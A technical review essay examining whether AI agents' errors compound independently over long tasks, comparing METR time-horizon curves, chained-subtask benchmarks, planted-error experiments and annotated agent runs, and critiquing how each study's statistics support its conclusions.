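Differences between tasks can have the same effect. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 4.4 hours for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 30 hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but the agent succeeds on 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of forty-hour tasks, matching the Weibull in the table. This mixture produces fewer early failures than the Weibull, with a 99% horizon of nearly seven minutes. To match the Weibull there too, the suite would also need a few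 tasks that are very hard for their length. With enough kinds of task, a mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any Weibull curve with *κ* below 1, so this explanation can't be ruled out from the curve alone. Ord raised the problem in a footnote to the 2025 essay, but the 2026 post does not return to it.

Tasks of equal length differ a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If length alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would have been all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

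Task length is also confounded with difficulty across the suite, as Hamilton acknowledges. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily again. METR's 30-minute tasks probably happen to be about as hard as its 2-minute ones. Reading the results as a survival curve would instead imply that agents run almost no risk of failing between the second minute and the thirtieth.

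A few tasks can affect the long end just as much. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a handful of long machine-learning problems that reward optimisation, which the model is especially good at. Confounding could also make the fall in hazard look smaller than it is. If long tasks tend to be harder per minute, self-correction could be stronger than the curve suggests.

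Two other features of the data lower *κ*. One is that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The 80% horizon went from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to nearly a quarter, much closer to the one third expected under a constant hazard. If these failures come from misread instructions or faulty tasks, they concentrate risk at the start but are unrelated to whether agents repair errors later.

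The other is error in the human times. METR estimates that one person's time on a task is within a factor of three of the true length only 80% of the time. Such errors put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which flattens the curve. METR roughly corrected for this by adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards. Its Weibull results for Opus 4.6 imply a *κ* of about 0.5 before the correction and 0.66 after it. The correction is very uncertain, but it suggests that noise explains only part of the departure from a constant hazard.

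*κ* is below 1 for every model, but this may reflect the task suite rather than self-correction. Every model attempted the same tasks, with the same errors in the human times, so a quirk of the suite would show up in all of them. The stability of *κ* over several years fits this explanation well. If *κ* measured the ability to recover from mistakes, we might expect it to have changed as models improved.

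The gap between humans and AI agents is better evidence, because a quirk of the task suite should affect both. But the human curve pools people of differing skill, while each agent has its own curve, so Ord's original caution about pooling still applies. The task lengths are also based on the times of the humans who succeeded, so the human curve is not independent of the scale used to measure it.

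The cause of the falling hazard doesn't matter to someone who gives an agent a random task from a similar collection and knows only its length. They can use whichever curve predicts best, and assuming a constant hazard will overestimate success on short tasks and underestimate it on long ones. But someone deciding whether to keep watching an agent nine hours into a task needs to know the hazard within that run. That hazard could be constant, or even rise, as in the puzzles Guo and colleagues studied, while the hazard across tasks falls.

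## Do long chains succeed more or less often than multiplication predicts?

METR's data come from separate tasks of different lengths. A more direct test of the independent-step formula is to measure how often an agent passes each part of a task on its own, multiply those rates, and compare the product with how often the agent completes the whole task. Two benchmarks from 2026 tried something like this and reached opposite conclusions. In *APIFlow-Bench*, agents completed long chains nearly twice as often as multiplication predicts, while *Beyond pass@1* reports that success falls faster than predicted.

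Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, explain what a fair comparison needs. Suppose an agent completes each of four code repairs 80% of the time when it does them separately. Multiplication predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time, so a 41% success rate would not suggest that long tasks cause extra difficulty. A 10% rate would suggest that, but the later repairs might have been harder to begin with, or the agent's earlier edits might have made them harder. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to test the same agent on the same repairs, starting each one from code in which the earlier repairs are complete.

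### Twenty subtasks in a simulated service

*APIFlow-Bench*, from the software company Postman, comes close to this design. It has 13 "worlds", each a simulated web service with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly data request fails because an access token has expired, and the agent must refresh the token and report the latest reading. Each subtask is also a separate task, starting from the state left by a successful run of the earlier subtasks. In a chain, the agent starts at the beginning of the storyline and must reach the goal of a later subtask. Nineteen models attempted 241 single subtasks and 226 chains, five times each.

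The prediction for a chain is the product of the pass rates on its subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, so the prediction for twenty-subtask chains is 35% (0.949^20), but it completed 73% of them. Across all models, the predicted and actual pass rates were both about 84% for two-subtask chains. For twenty-subtask chains, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

The 41.4% is an average of products calculated separately for each model and world. Raising the overall pass rate on single subtasks, 92.9%, to the power of 20 would give only 23%. Most of the gap between these two figures probably comes from differences in pass rates among models and worlds. Because the 41.4% already accounts for those differences, they can't explain the remaining surplus of 33 points.

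### How many of the twenty subtasks counted?

The Postman researchers suggest that selective grading explains part of the surplus. A chain passes if the final answer and final state are correct, along with any earlier state that a later subtask depends on. There are few such dependencies by design, and the instruction describes one goal instead of listing twenty. The median successful run made 14 tool calls, so agents must have skipped many of the chain's subtasks. As a rough guide, the predicted 41% corresponds to a pass rate of about 96% per subtask. At that rate, an agent would complete seven subtasks in a row about 74% of the time. Independent errors could therefore produce the observed result if only about a third of the subtasks counted.

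They also suggest that competence is correlated within a run, so an agent that handles the early subtasks well tends to handle the later ones well too. Since the predictions already use each model's own pass rates in each world, this would have to involve differences between runs of the same model in the same world. Agents may also learn as they go. An agent that has already worked out how a service handles logins can use that knowledge in later subtasks, while an agent given a single subtask has to work it out first. The benchmark doesn't measure how much of the surplus comes from grading rather than competence.

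Results from the worlds with the strictest grading suggest that grading matters a great deal. In two of the eleven worlds with full-length chains, the grader also checked intermediate steps that the instruction didn't mention. A scripted reference solution passed the twenty-subtask chain in both worlds, but no model ever did, so models there did not succeed more often than multiplication predicts. The 74.4% excludes these two worlds, and including them lowers it to 60.9%. That is still more than multiplication predicts, because even a prediction of 100% for both worlds would raise the average prediction only to 52%.

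In the other nine worlds, 77% of failed runs had put the service into the correct final state but then submitted a wrong or incomplete answer. All but two of these 169 runs came from two worlds, where only 4% and 18% of runs passed. In the remaining seven worlds, about 92% of the twenty-subtask runs passed, almost the same as the pass rate on single subtasks. Lengthening the chain therefore made little difference in seven worlds but made most or all runs fail in four. A small risk at every step would not produce this pattern. A few obstacles that stop almost every agent that meets them seem a more likely explanation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and argues that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

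The results are less precise than the number of runs suggests because the worlds vary so much. Five attempts at the same chain share a world, so they carry less information than five independent observations. The Postman researchers therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole worlds (a cluster bootstrap). GPT-5.5's 90% interval on the twenty-subtask chains runs from 45.5% to 90.9%, and every model's interval overlaps every other's. Treating a model's 55 runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide. The effect is larger when all the models are pooled. If the 855 runs in the nine worlds were independent, the standard error of the 74.4% figure would be 1.5 percentage points, but the variation between worlds makes it at least 12.

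Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to turn out alike. Given five attempts at each of the benchmark's tasks, every model passed between 85% and 92% of them at least once, but the share passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest share, 42%, and passed 68.5% of single attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 68.5% chance of success, the model would have passed only 15% of tasks all five times and nearly all of them at least once. For the leading models, the share of tasks passed all five times was only two to four percentage points below the pass rate on single attempts, so they mostly failed the same tasks each time.

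### Does success fall faster than multiplication predicts?

*Beyond pass@1* compares separate tasks of different lengths instead of building long tasks out of short ones. It groups 396 tasks by how long a human would need: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to two hours (long), and more than two hours (very long). Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of harness, and 23,392 runs were completed. To test the formula, the study counts a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four.

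The claim that success falls faster than the formula predicts rests on two examples. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% on long tasks, but the model passed 22%. Mistral Nemo passed 53.5% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 29% on medium tasks, but the model passed 12%. The table applies the same calculation to all ten models, using results from the simpler harness.

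| Model | Short tasks | Medium, predicted | Medium, observed | Long, predicted | Long, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 88% | 96% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 65% | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 54% | 53% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 37% |
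| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% | 48% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 6% | 9% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Average | 76% | 62% | 60% | 46% | 51% |

Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. On medium tasks, four did better, five did worse and one matched the prediction. The average success rate on long tasks was 50.5%, compared with 46% for the average of the ten models' separate predictions. This is a fairer comparison than raising the average success rate on short tasks to the fourth power, which gives 34% but ignores the differences between models.

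Qwen3 30B's shortfall could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on short tasks runs from about 67% to 84%. Raising those two figures to the fourth power widens the gap between them, giving predictions of 20% and 51%. The observed 22% is within that range.

The bigger problem is that no one counted the steps. A long task takes a human at least six times as long as a short one, so a factor of four is a low estimate when measured by human time. When measured by the agent's actions, the right factor depends on the kind of work. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The average score for partial completion fell only from 0.74 on short document tasks to 0.71 on very long ones, but from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks.

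Longer tasks also required harder work. A short software task might involve fixing one function, while a very long one might involve moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on very long tasks. This difference suggests that the longer tasks were harder from the start, because the benchmark orders subtasks from simplest to hardest and earlier errors have had little chance to cause failure at the first one. *Beyond pass@1* instead presents the difference as evidence that errors at different steps are correlated.

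### Chains in which every part counts

*R-HORIZON* (2025) links maths problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem, and it counts a chain as correct only if every answer is right. Accuracy on these chains is below the product of the pass rates on the separate problems, and the gap grows as the chains get longer. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of problems from a 2025 competition when given them one at a time. Multiplication predicts that it would solve about 51% of five-problem chains, but it solved 24.6%. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) had already found that most models score below the multiplied rate on linked pairs of school maths problems.

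The product already predicts how often every answer will be right, so grading that requires every answer to be right can't alone push success below it. Models often stopped before reaching the last problem, and they spent more of their reasoning on the early ones. A test on single problems doesn't measure how well a model manages a long series, and training can improve that skill separately. After training on single problems, one small model solved 95.6% of them individually but only 8.4% of eight-problem chains, where multiplication predicts about 70%. When trained on chains of four, the same model solved 94.6% individually and 50.6% of the eight-problem chains, where multiplication predicts about 64%.

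Success rates can also change with how an agent receives its tasks. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined existing desktop tasks into chains of two to four and counted a chain as complete only if every task in it succeeded. When GPT-5.5 received the tasks one at a time, it passed 63% of them and completed 31% of the chains. When it received them all in one prompt, it passed 49% and completed 15%. Multiplying the task pass rates over the mix of chain lengths predicts that roughly 27% and 14% of chains would be completed, close to the actual rates. Multiplication therefore works fairly well here, but only with success rates measured inside the chains, which differ between the two formats.

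An agent's own earlier work can lower its success rate too. Peng and colleagues cite a coding benchmark, ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

Success can drop even more sharply when an agent can't skip any steps. In one test in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the agent follows a hidden path by looking up each point to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over eight steps. Multiplication predicts 76% over sixteen steps, but the model succeeded 13% of the time. The results are noisy, though. A smaller model's success rate rose from 7% at four steps to 33% at sixteen.

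The same study found that the formula's curve fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. It also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the hazard was rising. The drop doesn't show this, because the averages include runs that had already gone wrong. If agents rarely recover, as the study reports, accuracy across all runs will fall even when the hazard is constant.

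Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested agents on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks in the HORIZON benchmark. On the robot tasks, success for GPT-5 models fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at three greater lengths. If errors were independent, success would fall to 41% only if the second length were about twelve times the first, but the benchmark adds only a few subtasks. However, the models had to write their whole plan before seeing the result of any action, so they could not correct mistakes. These results are therefore weak evidence about agents that get feedback after each step.

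HORIZON's web and operating-system results have a different problem. Wang, Bai and colleagues built the longer tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had passed every time in a baseline run. Multiplying 100% pass rates predicts success at any length, so every failure looks worse than predicted. But some of those passes were probably lucky. An agent with a true 80% chance of passing each of four such tasks would complete all four only 41% of the time, even if the length added no difficulty.

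### Why the results differ

Differences in grading, type of work and task difficulty can explain most of the disagreement between *APIFlow-Bench* and *Beyond pass@1*. Agents in *APIFlow-Bench* could skip subtasks that the prediction counted, which probably explains much of their higher-than-predicted success. Overall success in *Beyond pass@1* was not clearly below the prediction, and its steepest declines were in software, where longer tasks required more actions and were also harder. Clustered errors may have contributed to the higher-than-predicted success in *APIFlow-Bench*, but neither benchmark isolates their effect.

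Errors within one system can also push success both above and below the product. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax, predicts success above the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and below it when errors are spread out or handoffs between agents introduce new ones. These effects can cancel, so even a close match wouldn't prove independence. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the agreement at two subtasks is an average over worlds that differ widely from the product in opposite directions.

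If every stage is necessary, the chain rule implies that a gap between the predicted and actual success rates comes from at least one stage where runs that passed all the earlier stages succeed at a different rate than on the separate task. Peng and colleagues propose comparing these two rates stage by stage to find where they differ. They caution that the stage where a shortfall appears may not have caused it, since an early mistake can go unnoticed until a later stage depends on it.

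## Does one mistake cause the next?

In 2024, the team behind SWE-agent, an early coding agent, reported that 90.5% of its file edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did once an attempt had failed. This gap could arise even if failed attempts had no effect on later ones. The first figure includes edits that worked on the first try (about 78% of all edits, if both figures describe the same edits), and the edits that failed at first were probably harder.

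Errors can cluster because one causes the next, or only because error rates vary, for example between tasks. The difference matters because catching the first error prevents the later ones only if it would have caused them.

### Mistaking difficulty for damage

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) shows how easily the effect of earlier mistakes can be confused with differences in problem difficulty. A coding agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of real software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If attempts were independent and every problem equally hard, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang assumes that failed attempts stayed in the model's context, the text it reads before it acts, and attributes the 17-point shortfall to them. Under this explanation, each step of a retry is about seven times as likely to go wrong as a step of the first attempt.

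Yang also reports results for two agents that started every retry afresh, so earlier failures could not have misled them. Over five attempts, they fell short of the same kind of prediction by even more, 37 and 35 points. Yang attributes those gaps to differences in task difficulty, but that would explain Verdent's results too. If an agent always solved 69% of problems, never solved 17% and had an even chance on the other 14%, it would solve 76% at the first attempt and 81% within three, even if earlier failures did no harm. Yang's model fits the Verdent result closely only because Yang chose its one remaining parameter to match it.

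Programs that predict whether a run will fail have the same problem. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Published scores are often between 0.85 and 0.94, but Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that such scores may largely reflect which tasks are hard, rather than early signs of failure in the run. In their example, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A program that gives every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, scores 0.90 across the twenty runs but only 0.5 within each task.

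Across 80,036 SWE-agent runs by older Llama models, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained predictors that did read the runs, and tested whether they could tell a model's successes from its failures on the same task. These scored 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger coding model, they still scored about 0.5 after twenty turns. Predictors trained on the internal activity of two other models averaged 0.51 over the first ten turns.

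If visible early mistakes usually led to further mistakes that made the run fail, the first few turns should predict the outcome better than they do. But the predictors that used data from the runs relied on fairly simple features, such as message lengths, repetition and error messages. They could easily miss a false belief that causes problems much later.

### Unusual tool calls

*Capable but Unreliable* also compares runs by the same model on the same task, using 515 combinations of model and task in which some of the three runs succeeded and others failed. For each task, Lee counted a tool as usual if more than half of the successful runs by other families of models had used it. The tools used in successful runs overlapped more with the usual tools than those used in failed runs did. The overlap, measured as the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.06 higher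 on average.

Lee then examined 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls. After adjusting for each run's overall tendency to use unusual tools, an unusual call raised the chance that the next call was also unusual by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 18.1%. *Capable but Unreliable* concludes that unusual calls are self-reinforcing, because each one changes what the agent knows and makes it harder to return to the usual path.

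The errors do cluster, and adjusting for each run's average tends to understate the clustering in sequences this short. It is much less certain that one mistake causes the next.

An unusual call is not always an error. Some tasks can be solved either by searching the web or by querying a service directly, and an agent that takes the less common route will make several unusual calls in a row without doing anything wrong. The same happens when an agent uses one unusual tool to page through a long list. Unusual calls were also nearly as self-reinforcing in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points), which we would not expect if most of them were mistakes.

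Events during a run can also confound the comparison. Suppose a login fails halfway through, and the agent has to use unusual tools for its next six calls. The failed login explains all six, but the first of them doesn't cause the second. Adjusting for the run's average doesn't remove this effect, because the failed login affects only part of the run. Lee acknowledges that an unseen factor within a run might cause both unusual tool use and failure.

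The evidence on timing is also ambiguous. Successful and failed runs did not reliably differ in their use of the usual tools during the first half. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift, but the same pattern would appear if something else went wrong first and the agent tried unusual tools in response. Runs that made their first unusual call earlier were also no more likely to fail, which is surprising if each unusual call makes more of them likely and they lead to failure.

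A mistake might even help an agent deal with later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that after agents had repaired one error, they repaired 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first repair, but that repair also shows that they could already fix some errors of that type.

### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by planting the errors themselves. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn and adds its number to a running total. It needs no plan and no outside knowledge. A turn counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already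 wrong.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate.

To find out why accuracy declines over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any decline since the first turn can only come from the length of the text. If accuracy falls further when more of the earlier answers are wrong, the errors must be the cause, because the length and the task are the same.

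Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, and it fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text with many wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of errors increased. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, though this works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

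These results show that past errors can cause new ones. Task difficulty can't explain them, because the researchers chose how many errors each history contained. The results are weaker evidence of how much one error among fifty correct steps would matter, because the effect grew with the share of wrong answers and some histories contained only wrong answers.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

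Sinha and colleagues found that prior mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not protect them from the effect of earlier mistakes. The Qwen3 models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their written reasoning, so they may have been immune because they worked out each turn afresh. An agent that has to build on its earlier work can't always do this.

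Reasoning gives less protection when the earlier mistake is a wrong attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems together with wrong solutions and told them to check those solutions first. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics competitions.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
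| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |

The leading models of the time lost only a few points of accuracy. Explicitly warning the open models that the solution was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. On an arithmetic puzzle, Cheng and colleagues found that the models' new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solutions than the answers they gave when starting from scratch. The models seemed to be reusing parts of the wrong solutions despite the warning.

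### Copying a mistake and building on it

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested which part of a recorded mistake leads models to repeat it. In six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, recording a failed tool call and its error message raised the chance that a model would pick the same call again, out of four candidates, from 6% to 54%. Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one and attributed 83% of the effect to the text of the call itself. The models were copying what they had just written, and the error message did little to prevent this.

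Deleting the failed call made exact repeats more common, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. The tendency to copy weakened as models got larger, so it may matter much less in leading agents.

A mistake can also spread without making the model any more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process 400 records and number each one. The model never lost count in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

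After the altered number, each step was a correct addition to a wrong total. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count none of those steps as errors, but someone who needed the right numbers would count all of them. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, the most common kind of error specific to long tasks was a step that was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result. A log of such a run shows a cluster of wrong results even though the agent made only one mistake.

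Errors can also cluster without an initial mistake. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, the model lost count in all 20 runs and rarely recovered.

### When the mistake is also in the world

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed agent runs by searching for notes that the agent had kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it is stuck on something it can't do.

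Unlike a wrong total, an agent's mistake can change files and databases as well as the text that the model reads. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent is shown. This leaves out the effects of any changed files or databases.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied both parts in newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one benchmark, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right values. The researchers paused 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value. They had the two models continue each run from the same saved state with different versions of the history, and measured how many of the next few missing or wrong entries ended up correct.

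The figure was 50% with the original history. It fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, even though this removed an error. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content.

If the main harm came from seeing a mistake in the history, removing the mistake should have helped. One possible explanation is that the wrong value was still in the grid, and the edited history gave the model no reason to go back to it. But that could account for only part of the loss. Most of it came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

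Their second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They paused runs just after the agent had changed a database, then independently varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the message to the agent reported success. The table shows how often the models then completed the whole task, with 260 runs per cell.

| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
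|---|---|---|
| Change took effect | 49% | 38% |
| Change did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

A failed change did little harm if the agent was told about it. In that case 45% of runs completed the task, compared with 49% when nothing had gone wrong, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrongly told that the change had succeeded, only 28% did. Many of the extra failures may not have involved a second mistake, since the missing change alone could make the task fail.

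The false reports of failure are clearer evidence that one error can cause another. In 40 of the 65 tasks, the change had added a row to the database. When told that the change had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when correctly told that it had succeeded. The failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a confirmation, so this difference may explain part of the result. The researchers also created these errors by altering the database or the message. An agent's own bad decision may be harder to correct, because the reasoning behind it remains in the history.

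To measure the full effect of such a decision, researchers have to return to the point just before it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) proposes restoring the environment to that point, substituting a different action and letting the agent continue. It compares five of these continuations with five that replay the original action, since the agent might have recovered by itself. The repetitions are essential because, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) warns, resampling one step also resamples every random choice after it, so a single rerun that ends differently doesn't show that the original step caused the failure.

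## What do annotated runs show about how errors start, spread and get repaired?

Experiments with planted errors show that one mistake can cause another, but not how often this happens when agents make their own mistakes. Finding that out requires reading ordinary runs and marking the steps that went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs this way in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and released many of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

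Of these runs, 565 were attempts to fix real software issues, 102 were analyses of biological data, and the other 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A step counted as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and led away from any way of solving the task. Just looking something up did not count as an error. Two people independently searched each run for its first wrong step and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the software and terminal runs, the team also took labels for every step from existing datasets, then checked and standardized them.

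The table divides the runs by whether the agent solved the task and whether the annotators marked any step as wrong.

| | At least one wrong step | No wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 804 |
| Task failed | 783 | 588 |

In 37% of runs, the agent either solved the task despite a wrong step or failed without one. The independent-step assumption rules out both outcomes, because under it a run fails exactly when it contains an error. The 588 failures without a wrong step make up 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe them as building up gradually, with no single turning point, but some may have other causes. For example, an agent can fail because it never does something necessary, even if none of the steps it takes looks wrong at the time.

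### Do errors come in clusters?

Errors in these runs were far from independent. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

If steps follow a two-state chain, these rates imply that 4.8% of software steps and 11.2% of terminal steps go wrong in the long run. The table shows how many runs of average length we would expect to contain no error at these rates.

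| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 28 | 33 |
| Error-free runs if the same errors were independent | 25% | 2% |
| Error-free runs predicted by the chain | 42% | 16% |
| Error-free runs observed | 54% | 55% |

The chain does better than independence but still predicts too few error-free runs, partly because runs differ in length. If half the terminal runs had 15 steps and half had 51, the average would still be 33, but the chain would predict that 24% of runs are error-free instead of 16%, which is still far below the actual 55%.

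Errors also seem to remain more likely after a mistake, even once the agent has taken a correct step. In the chain, one correct step is enough to remove the effect of an earlier mistake. Combining the published counts with the average position of the first mistake gives a rough estimate that, in both kinds of task, about 2% of steps went wrong when the run had no earlier mistake. Once a run contained a mistake, the chance of an error straight after a correct step was roughly 10% to 15%.

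This could happen because some runs are more error-prone than others from the start, or because the first mistake does lasting damage. The transition rates pool all runs, so we can't use them to determine how much each contributes.

They do rule out the simplest kind of variation between runs, in which some runs are error-free and the rest all have the same constant error rate. In runs with at least one mistake, about 10% of software steps and 22% of terminal steps were wrong. If errors within those runs were independent, the error rate after a wrong step would be about the same, but it was 40% for software and 58% for terminal tasks. The error rate could also rise for a while during a run without one error causing the next, as in the earlier example of the failed login.

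Rahman and colleagues had an AI judge classify 6,967 mistakes as either fresh or caused by an earlier one. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes, so many of the faulty actions probably resulted from earlier misjudgments.

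About 45% of the mistakes were labeled fresh, an average of nearly three per flawed run. If these labels are right, preventing the first mistake in a run would often leave others. But the labels are judgments made from reading the record, and a second AI judge agreed only moderately about which mistakes were fresh.

### How early do runs go wrong?

In TRAVERSE's flawed terminal runs, the first mistake came at a median of step 7, and the median run length was 24 steps. In its flawed software runs, the first mistake came at a median of step 14, and the median length was 23 steps. If the risk of a first mistake were constant at about 2% per step, it would typically come just before the middle of a flawed run, which is later than in the terminal runs and earlier than in the software runs.

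Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, also found early mistakes in terminal tasks. They annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven models with three harnesses, marking the "decisive" error that led to each failure. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. Both teams took many of their runs from the same public collection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data.

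The first visible evidence of failure came later, at a median of about step 16, according to Zhao and colleagues. In one run, an agent tried to move into a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent built an entire website in the wrong directory and found out only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

They also marked the point after which the agent made no successful correction, which came at a median of about step 12. In 39% of failed runs, this point came immediately after the decisive error. The agent may never have tried to repair the error after that, so it may still have been repairable.

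Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two sources, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. They don't report how well people would agree with Claude's annotations. People had already marked a decisive step in those 88 runs, though, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of runs and earlier than theirs in 42%.

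The instructions favoured early steps because Claude had to record the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. Hindsight may also affect human annotators, since someone who knows that a run failed can usually find an early choice to blame, even if the same choice often turns out well in other runs.

An early mistake may not affect an agent's behaviour until late in the run. The agent in the wrong directory, for example, would have used much the same tools had it been in the correct one. Early mistakes can therefore be consistent with the gradual drift that Lee reported in *Capable but Unreliable*, where successful and failed runs didn't reliably differ in their choice of tools during the first half.

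The studies also cover different failures. Nearly half of the failures Rahman and colleagues studied had no first mistake to locate, and gradual drift may describe some of them better. Drift in tool use can therefore follow an early mistake or occur without one, so it is poor evidence of when a run went wrong.

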